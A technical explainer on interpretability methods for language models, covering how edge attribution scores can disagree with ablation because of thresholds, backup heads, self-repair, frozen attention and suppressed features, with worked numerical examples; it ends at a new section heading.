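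Whether harmful weights should be removed depends on what we want to explain. A harmful edge may explain why a model made a mistake on one prompt. Olah and colleagues mention a hypothesis that interference weights are one cause of adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model fail. But the same edge is noise if we want to describe the circuits that training was building. Olah and colleagues lean towards ignoring interference weights in work on alignment, but say that this view needs serious scrutiny.

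### A better measure or better features

Turner and colleagues describe effectiveness, ERA and TWERA as quite similar. They see little to gain from refining these measures further, because pruning by effectiveness already reaches about the density that seems possible based on helpfulness. They still want scalable substitutes like ERA and TWERA, because effectiveness and helpfulness take too much compute to calculate for most weight families in a large model.

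The evidence that expected attribution and effectiveness are similar comes from a modified version of expected attribution. Like effectiveness, this version recalculates the target's activation without the weight, so it accounts for inhibition. The original version, ERA, gives a complete inhibitor a score of zero, and the comparison doesn't show that it would rank weights equally well.

Arora and colleagues' methods easily beat ERA and TWERA, which also seems to contradict the claim that a better measure would gain little. The difference may come from the models. In the toy network, the features are correct by construction and only about 1% of the ideal weights are nonzero, so a good measure can pick out a small set of useful weights. In the language model, a perfect measure would still leave tens of millions of weights.

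Turner and colleagues therefore suspect that the larger problem is the basis, meaning the set of tokens and features that the weights connect. A model may learn a simple rule that looks complicated when expressed in individual tokens. For example, tokens that end a word tend to come before tokens that begin one. With 1,000 tokens of each kind, describing this rule token by token takes a million weights. With one feature for "a word has just ended", it takes 1,000 weights into the feature and 1,000 out of it. In the token basis, most of the million weights could be helpful, so we couldn't learn from any ranking of them that 2,000 weights are enough once the feature is included.

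## Thresholds, cancellation and backup routes beyond the target

An edge can carry a large, useful signal and still make no difference when we cut it. The target may stay below its threshold or already be at its maximum, another path may cancel the signal, or a later component may make up for its loss.

### Thresholds and saturation

Suppose edges from A and B each contribute 1.5 to a target, so each edge has a score of 1.5 and their sum is z = 3. The table compares two possible targets, one with a threshold of 2 and one that saturates at 1.

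| Target's output | Both edges | Without A | Without B | Without either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| max(0, z − 2) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| min(z, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The target with the threshold needs both edges to fire. On an input where B is inactive, A still contributes 1.5 and scores 1.5, but the target's output is zero with or without it. A's signal reduces the further input the target needs from 2 to 0.5, but has no effect on behaviour until another source supplies the rest.

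The saturated target needs only one edge, and there are at least three ways to say how important each one is:

- The score gives each edge 1.5.
- Single ablation gives each edge 0.
- An even split gives each edge 0.5. To calculate it, we average over the two orders in which we could remove the edges. The first edge we remove costs nothing and the second costs 1. This average is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing credit.

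All three numbers are correct, but they measure different things. The score measures how much signal an edge delivers, single ablation measures what the network would lose if only that edge failed, and the even split gives each edge an equal share of the credit for the output. Only the even split adds up to the total effect of 1, since the scores add up to 3 and the single ablations to 0. The disagreement is therefore partly about what "importance" means, which no experiment can settle.

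Like the score, the even split can't distinguish a target that needs both edges from one that needs only one of them. With the threshold target, removing the first edge has an effect of 1 and removing the second has no effect, so each edge again gets 0.5. We can distinguish the two cases by subtracting the two single effects from the joint effect, which gives 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 for the redundant edges and 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 for the edges that only work together.

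Both arrangements seem to occur in language models. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) classified connections in GPT-2's circuit for the "Mary" task as AND gates, OR gates and "adders". The connections that met at an AND gate almost always came from components with different functions. OR gates, which represent redundancy, usually joined functions in nearby layers.

### Paths that cancel

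Later components can also cancel a signal after it has changed its target's activation. Suppose component P adds 2 to the logit of the correct token, and a later component N takes P's output as input and subtracts 1.4 from the same logit. P's direct effect is 2, but if we remove P, N no longer subtracts 1.4, so the logit drops by only 0.6. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, use an example like this to explain erasure, in which a later component partly cancels an earlier one's effect.

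We can't tell from the contributions to the logit in a clean run whether this is happening. If N took its input from an earlier component that also drives P, P and N would still contribute 2 and −1.4. Removing P would then leave N unchanged, and the logit would fall by the full 2. To tell the cases apart, we have to either trace N's inputs or remove P and measure how N changes.

Cancellation makes the effect of removing P look small. It also makes N look harmful, because removing N alone raises the correct logit by 1.4. Cancellation is one of the main reasons language models appear to repair themselves.

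### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

The early evidence of compensation, from 2022 to 2024, comes from models that are now old. Wang and colleagues found the first well-known case while studying the "Mary" task. Three "name-mover" heads in GPT-2 small attend to the correct name and copy it to the output. When these heads were removed, other heads that normally contributed little began to copy the name instead. The researchers called these backup name-mover heads.

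They also found two negative name-mover heads, which attend to the correct name and lower its logit. They speculated that these heads limit the model's confidence so that its mistakes produce a smaller loss. *Copy Suppression* (2023) later attributed 39% of the compensation for the missing name-movers to these two heads, which suppress the name less when no earlier component promotes it. The backup heads compensated through a different mechanism.

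McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, looked for compensation in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model. They used 1,209 prompts that test factual knowledge, such as which sport a person plays. For each prompt, they:

1. Recorded the direct effect of every attention and MLP layer on the logit of the model's top answer.
2. Replaced one layer's output with its output on another prompt, repeating this with 15 different prompts.
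3. Measured the direct effects of the later layers again and added up the changes.

In one example from "The Hydra Effect", removing attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more than before. The effect is named after the mythical monster that grows new heads when one is cut off. Late MLP layers also normally lowered the top answer's logit, but they lowered it less when an attention layer that promoted the answer was missing. Together, these two responses restored about 70% of the lost logit at the middle layers, where compensation was strongest. At layer 23 of 32, the size of the compensation explained 92% of the variance in the changes.

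Wang and colleagues suggested that models learn backups because of dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. Chinchilla was trained without dropout and still has backups, so dropout can't be the only cause. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training itself occasionally breaks components and so favors robustness, but they did not test this.

### Self-repair on ordinary text

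Both studies used narrow sets of prompts, and McGrath and colleagues removed whole layers at once. Rushing and Nanda instead removed single attention heads in several models, running most of them on a million tokens of general text. They defined self-repair as

self-repair = change in the correct logit − change in the head's direct effect

If removing a head takes away a direct effect of 0.5 but the logit falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

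Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes later components overcompensated and the correct logit rose. Some heads with large direct effects showed no clear relation between their direct effect on a token and the result of removing them.

Part of the repair came from normalisation. A model divides the final residual vector by a number proportional to the vector's length. Removing a head usually shortens the vector, so the model divides by a smaller number and every remaining contribution grows:

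change in logit = (r − 1) × original logit + r × change in direct effect

where r is the old divisor divided by the new one. Suppose the original logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and r is 1.02. The change is 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21, so a 2% change in the divisor makes up for more than half of the loss. No later component has responded to anything. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect, but they treat the figure as a rough guide.

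How often this kind of repair happens depends on the replacement value. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where its direct effect was largest, replacing the head's output with its output on other text shrank the divisor 91% of the time, and replacing it with zero shrank the divisor every time. Replacing a signal with zero, as the weight-times-activation score assumes, is therefore especially likely to trigger repair by normalisation.

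Erasure accounted for another part of the repair. A few neurons in the last MLP layer often did much of the repair, usually by suppressing the correct token less than before. On more than 40% of the tokens tested in a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, the neuron that repaired the most made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect, even though the layer has 11,008 neurons. The neurons involved varied with the prompt.

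Rushing and Nanda doubt that self-repair ruins circuit analysis. A few components matter far more than the rest, so an important one usually still stands out even if self-repair hides much of its effect. Components near the cut-off are harder to classify reliably, because self-repair may reduce the measured effect of one and not another.

### Are backups recruited or released?

Rushing and Nanda already had evidence that the supposed backups for the "Mary" heads can work without a failure to switch them on, since these heads also copy names on ordinary text. Rushing and Nanda suggest that several heads can do the same job and that the earliest one to do it signals that the job is finished. When they gave the backup heads the input that the name-movers normally receive, the backups began copying names too.

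Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) go further in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*. They argue that the components that seem to compensate already respond to the signal in the intact model, in proportion to its strength, and that removing the signal just removes this response.

They tested this on four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which had to judge statements true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact asserted. In each model, one or two neurons, the "core", accounted for 53% to 57% of the effect on the verdict. The researchers varied the core's signal along a scale they call the dose. A dose of +1 leaves the core as it is, −1 gives it its value on the partner statement, and 0 puts it halfway between. For each later component they fitted a straight line:

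contribution to the verdict = own + γ × dose

A component with a negative γ, called a counterweight, contributes more as the core's signal weakens. For example, with own = 1 and γ = −0.4, it contributes 0.6 in the intact model, 1 at dose 0 and 1.4 at dose −1. The component responds by the same rule at every dose, even though the increase looks like a backup switching on.

Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted at doses of +1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at the half doses with a median error of 9% of each component's range. This is good evidence against a sudden switch between doses of −1 and +1, though other smooth curves might fit equally well. In GPT-2's "Mary" circuit, seven of the ten testable heads followed the rule, and all seven were counterweights.

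Ordinary ablations can also be expressed as doses. Setting B, the always-on unit in the earlier example, to zero is a dose of −59. The straight-line rule held only between −1 and +1, and the responses levelled off beyond full reversal, so we can't rely on the rule to predict the result of such an ablation.

Ahmad and colleagues found that normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked. This is compatible with Rushing and Nanda's much higher figure, because replacing a neuron's value with one from a similar statement doesn't necessarily shorten the residual vector the way deleting a head does. The larger doubt is that counterweights may be less common elsewhere, since Ahmad and colleagues studied one task at one token position and chose components whose output weights visibly promote or suppress words related to truth.

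### Edges with opposite signs

Negative heads and counterweights also make it harder to assemble a circuit from ranked edges. If we rank edges by the absolute value of their scores, the circuit may include too many or too few that lower the metric, depending on how large the positive and negative scores are.

Suppose eight edges each raise a metric by 2, two edges each lower it by 3, and the effects simply add. The full model scores 16 − 6 = 10. We want a circuit with five edges:

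| How we choose the edges | Raising | Lowering | Circuit's metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest absolute value | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Four raising edges, then the largest remaining | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Raising edges only | 5 | 0 | 10 |

Ranking edges by the size of their scores gives a circuit that appears unable to do the task, although every edge in it has a real effect. Keeping only the edges that raise the metric gives a circuit that matches the full model's metric perfectly, but for the wrong reason, because it omits everything that opposes the answer. If one of the missing edges belongs to a component that counterbalances others, the circuit will respond differently from the model when we remove something else.

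Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) entered a competition on finding circuits with *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*. They took edge scores from EAP-IG, which averages gradients over blended prompts, and changed only how they selected edges. They observed that ranking by absolute value can select too many negative edges and make the circuit less faithful. They instead filled a fixed share of the circuit with the highest-scoring positive edges, then chose the rest by absolute value.

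The remedy reduced the gap between the circuit's behaviour and the model's in only three of the six combinations of model and task, and the best share of positive edges differed between them. On validation data for the "Mary" task in GPT-2, the gap fell from 0.041 to 0.022. For the final test, the researchers combined the remedy with a search for the connected set of edges with the highest total score. The gap narrowed by 1% to 5% in four combinations and widened in the other two, by about 15% in the worst case.

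An edge's sign can also change with the sample of data used to score it. When Nikankin and colleagues recalculated the scores on ten random resamples of the data, 9.1% of edges changed sign at least once for the "Mary" task in GPT-2, and 6.5% did so for multiple-choice questions in a Qwen model. Dropping the unstable edges from the GPT-2 circuit improved its performance on the task but more than doubled its distance from the full model's behaviour. Doing the task well can therefore require different edges from matching the full model.

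In early experiments, the connected-set search found sets of edges with much higher total scores than the usual greedy selection did, but the circuits were not much more faithful. The researchers take this as a sign that the edge scores differ from the edges' true importance. Redundancy could be one cause, because a total score assumes that separate effects add up. *Global Information Thresholding for Sufficient and Necessary Circuits* similarly criticises earlier selection methods for ignoring inhibitory edges, breaking paths and admitting "ghost" components that fail under intervention.

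### Tracing the downstream response

When an edge has a high score and cutting it does nothing, we can find out why by following the effect of the cut through the network:

1. Compare the target's pre-activation and activation before and after the cut. If only the pre-activation changes, the target is below its threshold or saturated.
2. If the activation changes but the metric doesn't, measure how much each later component contributes to the metric before and after the cut. Look for changes that offset the loss.
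3. Hold those components at their clean outputs and repeat the cut. If the metric now falls, their response was hiding the edge's effect.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, removed all three of GPT-2's name-mover heads. This reduced the model's preference for the correct name only from 2.57 to 2.29 logits, while the direct contribution of the eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When the researchers held the backups at their original outputs, the preference fell by a further 0.57 logits, which shows that the backups' response helped cause the model's resilience.

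### Removing components together

The third step works only if we know which components to hold, and joint ablation can find them. Removing the name-movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. But testing every pair is rarely practical, since even the 32,000-edge graph of GPT-2 small has about 512 million pairs of edges.

Gong and colleagues avoid this by choosing one set of components in advance. They measure the effect of removing each head outside the set, first with the set present and then with it absent, and rank the heads by how much the effect grows when the set is absent. They measure effect size by the probability-weighted variance of the logit changes, which is Turner and colleagues' measure of effectiveness apart from a factor of ½.

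Three edges into the saturated target, min(z, 1), show why the second measurement is necessary. They sit alongside a main edge that contributes 1.5, and the backup in the table sends 1.5 only when the main edge is missing.

| Edge | Score | Effect of removing it alone | Effect of removing it once the main edge is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active duplicate | 1.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Silent backup | 0 | 0 | 1 |
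| Irrelevant and silent | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The weight-times-activation score detects the duplicate, which single ablation misses, but it can't distinguish the backup from the irrelevant edge. Gong and colleagues prove more generally that a completely silent backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component under any score that uses only the component's own activation, gradient and single-ablation effect in the intact model.

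Their method ranked a known backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best intact-model score they tried and 50% for guessing. As a control, they removed other sets of three heads at similar depths, chosen so that removing them did similar damage. The figure fell to 40%, so the method was detecting which heads replace the name-movers in particular and not just which heads matter in a damaged model.

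The evidence from other mechanisms is weaker. Gong and colleagues compared their ranking with how much repair each head performed, which they measured by holding the head at its original output. The ranking agreed with the measurements in 11 of 12 tests, but the average correlation was only 0.12. The method also depends on the analyst choosing the right set to remove first.

Another option is to remove components in random groups, which Kramár and colleagues do to check whether their gradient estimates have missed anything important. They patch many random subsets of components and compare the average effect of the subsets that contain a given component with the average effect of those that don't. This estimates the component's effect correctly if the effects of separate components add up, but when components are redundant, the estimate depends on subset size.

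For the two redundant edges, suppose each ablated subset includes each edge with probability p. Removing A matters only if B is also removed, so the estimated effect of A is p. When p is small, the estimate is close to the single-ablation result of 0. When p = 0.5, it equals the even split of 0.5, and as p approaches 1, it approaches 1, the full effect of removing A when B is missing.

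## Attention patterns and suppressed features

The weight-times-activation score barely reflects some causes of a model's output. A feature can matter because it directs an attention head to a particular word or keeps another feature switched off, rather than because it sends a signal towards the output.

### What frozen attention leaves out

An attention head performs two computations. The query-key (QK) computation determines where the head reads. It turns the residual stream at the current position into a query and the stream at each position so far into a key. The dot product of a query and a key is the attention score for that pair of positions, and a softmax converts the scores into positive attention weights that add up to 1. The output-value (OV) computation determines what the head moves. It multiplies the vector from each position by a fixed matrix and adds up the results, each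 scaled by its attention weight.

Attribution graphs freeze the attention weights at their values from the original run, so their edges cover only the OV computation. Hanna and Ameisen still did this in 2026, as did Yang and colleagues.

*Circuit Tracing* illustrates this limitation with the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". The graph has strong edges from "Sally" features on the earlier token to the "Sally" logit. These edges are correct, but they show only that the model copied the name. It probably chose that name because the earlier "Sally" followed "Aunt", the word the model has just read. Older work on induction heads had already explained this choice, so the researchers concede that the graph could be considered a step backward.

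The same thing happens with a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended. The options are (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865, and the graph traces the answer "B" to a feature that activates on tokens following "(b)". It doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. In a separate investigation, the researchers found three features that activate on correct answers, and interventions showed that these features are crucial to the model's answer.

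Freezing attention can reverse the result of an experiment. Anthropic researchers studied a case in which Claude 3.5 Haiku began to answer a dangerous request, finished a sentence, and then refused with "However, I cannot". Features for the start of a new sentence seemed to promote "However". When the researchers set these features to zero with attention frozen, the model mostly refused directly, without the "However". When they let attention change, the model kept answering the request. The features' main role in the refusal was therefore to change where the model attended, which no edge in the graph could represent.

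### A weight and two activations

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extend the graphs to cover the QK computation. Their method, QK attribution, relies on the fact that the attention score is linear in the query position's vector and also linear in the key position's vector. If we write each vector as a sum of features, the attention score becomes a sum over pairs:

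attention score = Σ_i Σ_j a_i × b_j × (u_iᵀ W_QK v_j) + terms for biases and errors

Here a_i is the activation of feature i at the query position and u_i is its direction. For feature j at the key position, these are b_j and v_j. The matrix W_QK combines the head's query and key matrices, so the bracket is a fixed weight between two features. (Many recent models also rotate queries and keys according to their positions, which makes this weight depend on position.)

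Suppose that an earlier part of the "Aunt Sally" prompt had also mentioned someone called Tom. In this invented example, two pairs of terms contribute to the head's attention scores:

| Query side | Key side | Weight | Contribution at "Sally" | Contribution at "Tom" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Aunt" feature, activation 2 | "Name of an aunt or uncle", activation 3 at "Sally" and 0 at "Tom" | 0.5 | 3 | 0 |
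| Constant bias of 1 | "Any name", activation 1 at both | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The attention scores are 4 for "Sally" and 1 for "Tom". If we ignore all other positions, the softmax gives "Sally" a weight of e⁴ / (e⁴ + e¹), or about 95%. If a "Sally" feature has an activation of 2 and an OV weight of 1 to the "Sally" logit, its edge to that logit is 0.95 × 2 × 1 = 1.9.

The "name of an aunt or uncle" feature might have no OV weight to that logit, so its edge would be zero even though it makes the head attend more to "Sally" than to "Tom". Removing the feature lowers the attention score for "Sally" to 1, equal to that for "Tom". Each name then gets half of the attention, and the "Sally" edge falls from 1.9 to 1.0.

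Credit is also harder to assign when a term multiplies two activations. Removing either the "Aunt" feature or the "name of an aunt or uncle" feature eliminates the whole contribution of 3, so crediting each with 3 would count it twice. There are also many more terms to examine, because with a hundred active features at each position, one head has 10,000 pairs of features for a single pair of positions.

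### Which heads carry an edge

To know which QK computations to examine, we need to know which heads carry a given edge. This is difficult when the source and target are several layers apart. At each layer, the signal can stay in the residual stream or pass through any of the heads. With 12 heads per layer, three layers allow 13³ = 2,197 routes, not counting the different positions the signal could pass through.

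Kamath and colleagues avoid this by placing features at every layer. They train sparse autoencoders, dictionaries that rebuild the residual stream from a few active features, and draw edges only between adjacent layers. Each edge then has a part that stays in the stream, a part that passes through the MLP layer and a part that passes through attention. The share of the attention part that head h carries is its head loading:

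head loading = a_s × a_t × (v_tᵀ O_h V_h v_s) × attention weight of h

where a_s and a_t are the activations of the source and target, v_s and v_t are their directions, and O_h and V_h are the head's output and value matrices. The target's activation appears because the researchers ignore the autoencoders' encoder vectors, which aren't weights of a replacement model as a transcoder's are.

Signals between these features, however, pass through the original nonlinear MLP layers. Edges through those layers are therefore gradient estimates and may hold only for the prompt under study. The researchers accepted this drawback because their two alternatives, which rebuilt the outputs of attention layers, accumulated more error from layer to layer.

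### What QK attribution found

In the "Aunt Sally" prompt, a small set of heads carried "Sally" to the second "Aunt". Their largest QK terms suggested a combined search for any name and for names of aunts and uncles. To test this, Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of aunt/uncle" features at "Sally" from the QK computations of heads with high loadings, roughly 3% to 10% of the model's heads. The features could still affect the rest of the model directly. Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names instead.

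For the multiple-choice question, the heads that carried "B" generally tended to attend to correct answers, and did so more strongly when the context called for a multiple-choice answer. The researchers suppressed the "correct answer" features on option B and injected them into A or C, and report that the results support this mechanism. They traced these features back to features about 1945 and the end of the war, but could not complete the trace because error nodes obscured the inputs from other tokens.

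The most surprising case was the question of whether a banana is yellow. Haiku answers "Yes", and answers "No" when "red" replaces "yellow". In both graphs, features on "banana", many of them generic noun features, fed the feature that led to the answer. Nothing about these features explained why they should support "Yes" in one case and "No" in the other.

Different attention heads carried the edges for "yellow" and "red". The researchers call the first set concordance heads and the second discordance heads. Pairing banana features with yellow features raised the concordance heads' attention scores and lowered the discordance heads' scores, while pairing them with red features did the reverse. When the researchers suppressed a "yellow" feature and injected a "red" one into these heads' queries, the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". The same heads also seemed to check sums such as 18 + 5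 = 23, although the researchers did not find clear evidence that the model first computed the answer and then compared it with the one given.

Summing an edge over all heads hides the difference between these two cases. Ranking the sources would put similar banana features near the top for both prompts, even though the answers are opposite.

### Competition between positions

QK attribution explains an attention score, but the head's behaviour depends on how that score compares with the scores at other positions. In the example with Tom, the pair formed by the bias and "any name" contributes 1 to the attention scores for both "Sally" and "Tom", so removing it leaves the weights at 95% and 5%. The pair increases attention to "Sally" only relative to words that aren't names. Kamath and colleagues can inspect the contributions at every position, including negative ones, but they have no automatic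 way to identify which contributions stop a head from attending elsewhere.

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, measure causes after the softmax instead. Their method, ACC++, doesn't need trained features. It uses singular value decomposition to split a head's QK matrix into pairs of directions, so that

attention score = Σ_k (x_q · u_k) × σ_k × (v_k · x_k′)

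where x_q and x_k′ are the vectors at the query and key positions, u_k and v_k are the k-th pair of directions, and σ_k is the strength of the pair. Each term is again a weight multiplied by two activities. For a chosen head and pair of positions, ACC++ then does the following:

1. Split the vector at each position into the outputs of earlier components, and measure what each output contributes along each direction. Every combination of a component and a direction is a candidate signal.
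2. Rank the candidates by their effect on the attention weight, using integrated gradients.
3. Remove the highest-ranked signals one at a time until the attention weight falls below a threshold. The removed signals become edges.

Repeating this for earlier heads produces a circuit. On the "Mary" task in a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, the circuits averaged 215 edges, compared with 7,086 for an earlier version that used a linear approximation to attention. Franco and colleagues also had a language model describe each signal. The descriptions fitted reliably better than chance for 63% of signals in GPT-2 small, but only 31% in the Gemma model.

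The reasons for attending also varied between prompts for the same task. In GPT-2 small, the circuits grouped by the order of the names, while in Pythia-160M they depended more on small changes in wording. A QK explanation from one prompt may therefore not apply to another, even when both prompts use the same heads.

### Work shared among many heads

An edge can also depend on so many heads that listing their QK terms explains little. Kamath and colleagues had to intervene on many heads to change the answer to the "Aunt Sally" prompt, possibly because later heads compensated by attending to "Sally" when earlier ones stopped. When they froze the attention of all the other heads, they got the same effect by intervening on fewer than half as many. McGrath and colleagues found similar compensation when they removed whole layers.

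One response is to change the model. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (Draye, Lei and colleagues, 2025) gives each attention connection between two positions in GPT-2 a gate that is either open or closed, then trains the model further to use as few open gates as possible while keeping its loss close to the original. The resulting model uses 0.22% of its attention connections, and its loss rises from 3.48 to about 3.50.

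In attribution graphs for the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", accounting for 80% of the connection from "large" features to the "small" logit took more than forty heads in the original GPT-2 but only five in the sparse one. Across ten graphs, explaining 90% of an edge took 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions within heads in the sparse model. The time to attribute a graph's edges to heads fell from several hours to several minutes.

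These simpler explanations apply to the retrained model, and the original may work differently. The details can also vary between models and prompts. In Draye and colleagues' sparse GPT-2, features for "opposite" mainly affected the keys. Kamath and colleagues found "opposite" features on the query side when Haiku completed a French version of the prompt. Suppressing them made the model predict synonyms of "small" instead of "large".

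Another response is to replace the attention layers with sparse features, as transcoders do for MLP layers. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) combined one such replacement, Lorsa, with transcoders in a two-layer transformer. The combined graph recovered an induction circuit, but the model was too limited to show more interesting behaviour. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* describes a version that the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University built for Qwen3-1.7B. Its graphs include attention features as nodes, and selecting one shows the query-side and key-side features that contributed most to where it attends.

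### Features that matter because they are off

Attribution graphs include only active features, which keeps them manageable. But a feature's absence can explain the output if other features suppressed it.

*Circuit Tracing* gives the example of "can't answer" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku. If a user asks which sport Michael Batkin plays, these features are active and the model apologises that it doesn't know. They seem to be on by default when a user asks a question. If the user asks about Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model answers "Basketball".

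Suppose a "can't answer" feature F receives an input of 2 from features that are active for any question and −3 from "known answer" features. F is a ReLU unit with a weight of 2 to the logit for an apology. That logit also receives 3 from other sources, and the logit for "Basketball" is 5. The table shows what happens when we remove the "known answer" signal.

| | Signal present | Signal removed |
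|---|---|---|
| F's pre-activation | −1 | 2 |
| F's activation | 0 | 2 |
| F's contribution to the apology | 0 | 4 |
| Logit for the apology | 3 | 7 |
| Logit for "Basketball" | 5 | 5 |

Removing the signal changes the answer, but the edge from F to the apology scores zero because F is off. The edge from the "known answer" features to F contributes −3 because those features are active, but the graph omits it because F isn't a node. Adding F wouldn't help a ranking by influence, because F has no active route to the output, so its incoming edges have no influence either. Averages over a dataset miss complete inhibitors for a similar reason.

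Anthropic's experiments on Haiku partly support this account. Activating the "known answer" features on the question about Batkin made the model name a seemingly random sport. Suppressing those features on the question about Jordan sometimes made it express uncertainty. However, activating the "unknown name" features, which also promote "can't answer", did not make the model refuse the question about Jordan. The interventions also had to be strong compared with the features' normal activity, so the circuit is probably incomplete.

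### Finding silent features by contrast

The researchers found the relevant inactive features by comparing pairs of prompts, one about a known person and one about an unknown person, and keeping features that were active in at least one prompt of each pair. F is inactive for Jordan but active for Batkin, so they kept it.

We can then add F as a target in the graph for Jordan. Its incoming edges are 2 and −3, which add up to its pre-activation of −1, and the −3 edge comes from the feature that suppressed it. We can also use the contrast to score F's outgoing edge. If F's activation is 2 for Batkin, the weight times the difference in activation is 2 × (2 − 0) = 4. F would raise the apology's logit by this amount if it were as active for Jordan as for Batkin. Activation patching uses the same difference in activation.

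Choosing the second prompt requires some idea of what the model might otherwise have done. A prompt about an unknown athlete can reveal features for unfamiliar names, but not the features that would have stopped the model from answering a harmful question. The comparison will also include features that differ for trivial reasons, such as the spelling of "Jordan" and "Batkin", so the features it finds still need testing.

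*Circuit Tracing* suggests removing active features one at a time and recording which inactive features turn on, which would require no second prompt. This would find F in the example. But if two features each sent −3 to F, its pre-activation would be −4, and removing either one would raise it only to −1. F would stay off whenever only one feature was removed, even though the answer depended on its suppression.

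## How well edge scores predict the results of interventions

Thresholds, backup heads and frozen attention can make an edge's score disagree with the result of an intervention. To measure how often this happens, researchers have to intervene on many edges and compare the results with the scores. Few have done this for the weight-times-activation score itself. The closest test comes from attribution graphs, whose edges are source activations multiplied by virtual weights.

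### Attribution graphs and ablation

*Circuit Tracing* removed every feature, one at a time, on 20 prompts and used KL divergence to measure how much each removal changed the model's output probabilities. It then compared this effect with the feature's activation, its direct edge to the logit, and its influence on the logit over all paths.

Influence predicted the effects best, followed by direct edges and then activation alone. A feature's direct edge to the logit is its weight-times-activation score for that connection, so including the weight improved on activation alone. The score still missed effects that influence captured, probably because many features act through other features. In the earlier example, Q had no direct edge to the logit L but had an influence of 0.13 through T.

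The researchers also tested influence between features. They removed each feature in the graph and recorded how much the activation of each later feature changed, relative to its original value. Across 20 prompts, the Spearman correlation between influence and this change averaged 0.72. A Spearman correlation compares two rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. In the three scatter plots they published, few pairs of features combined high influence with no effect, or low influence with a large effect.

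This is good evidence that graphs contain information about causes, but it can miss some important errors. Influence has no sign, and the researchers took the absolute value of the change, so the test can't detect when a feature raises a target that it should lower according to the graph. The correlation also includes both strong and weak pairs, so it could be high because the graph separates pairs that interact from pairs that don't, even if it ranks the strongest pairs badly.

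Removing a cross-layer feature is also more complicated than removing a neuron, because the feature contributes to the MLP outputs of many layers. If we subtracted its contribution at every layer as the model ran, we could count the same effect twice, since a change at layer 2 may already alter the output of layer 3. The researchers instead calculated the changed MLP outputs for a range of layers in advance, held them fixed, and let only later layers respond. For pairs of features, the range ran from the source feature's layer to two layers above it, a choice they call arbitrary.

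### Predictions several layers later

A broader test compares the local replacement model, which the graph describes, with the original model. The researchers made the same change to both models at one token position and measured the resulting changes in their internal states at later layers. One layer later, the resulting changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular, so a similarity of 0.8 means they are about 37 degrees apart. If the two vectors were equally long, the squared error would be 2 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4.

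The differences grew with depth. The direction of the predicted change drifted gradually, but its size could become badly wrong after several layers. The researchers suspect this is because the local replacement model freezes the normalisation denominators, which would partly offset a large change in the original model.

Larger dictionaries of features reconstructed the MLP outputs better, but they predicted the direction of interventions' effects slightly less accurately and the size much less accurately. Accurate reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that a graph will predict the results of interventions.

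A note on the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes interpretability research, makes the same point with a toy problem about absolute values. The following invented example illustrates how a transcoder can give the right output for the wrong reason. Suppose a layer turns (x, y) into (|x|, |y|), and the input (3, −2) is very common in the training data. A transcoder could handle this input with a single feature:

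activation: ReLU((3x − 2y) / 13)

output: activation × (3, 2)

For the input (3, −2), the activation is 1 and the transcoder's output, (3, 2), matches the original layer's exactly. If we change x to 0, the original layer outputs (0, 2), but the transcoder outputs about (0.92, 0.62). The graph for the original prompt would have no error node at this layer, yet it would wrongly predict that changing x also changes the second output. Training might still favour this feature, because one active feature is sparser than two.

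### Why the case studies look better

The interventions on individual prompts in *Circuit Tracing* generally agreed with the graphs, which seems at odds with the decline over layers. One explanation is that these interventions were easier tests. The researchers changed whole groups of features, kept attention patterns fixed, and usually chose the range of layers that produced the largest effect. Some of the tested steps were also direct edges, which an intervention is almost certain to confirm when attention is fixed.

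The interventions also had to push features beyond zero. They often set a feature to the negative of its normal value, and sometimes even that was too weak. In the acronym example, a feature that promotes "A" as the second letter had only a minor effect at −1 times its normal activation, but a visible effect at −5 times. Ablating the feature to zero might have made it look unimportant.

For one addition problem, the graph correctly predicted which part of the answer would change, but not always what it would change to. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "36+59=" with 95, and its graph has separate paths for the last digit and the approximate size of the answer. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98, which fits the idea that it was now adding 9 and 9 to get the last digit. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for a number ending in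 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

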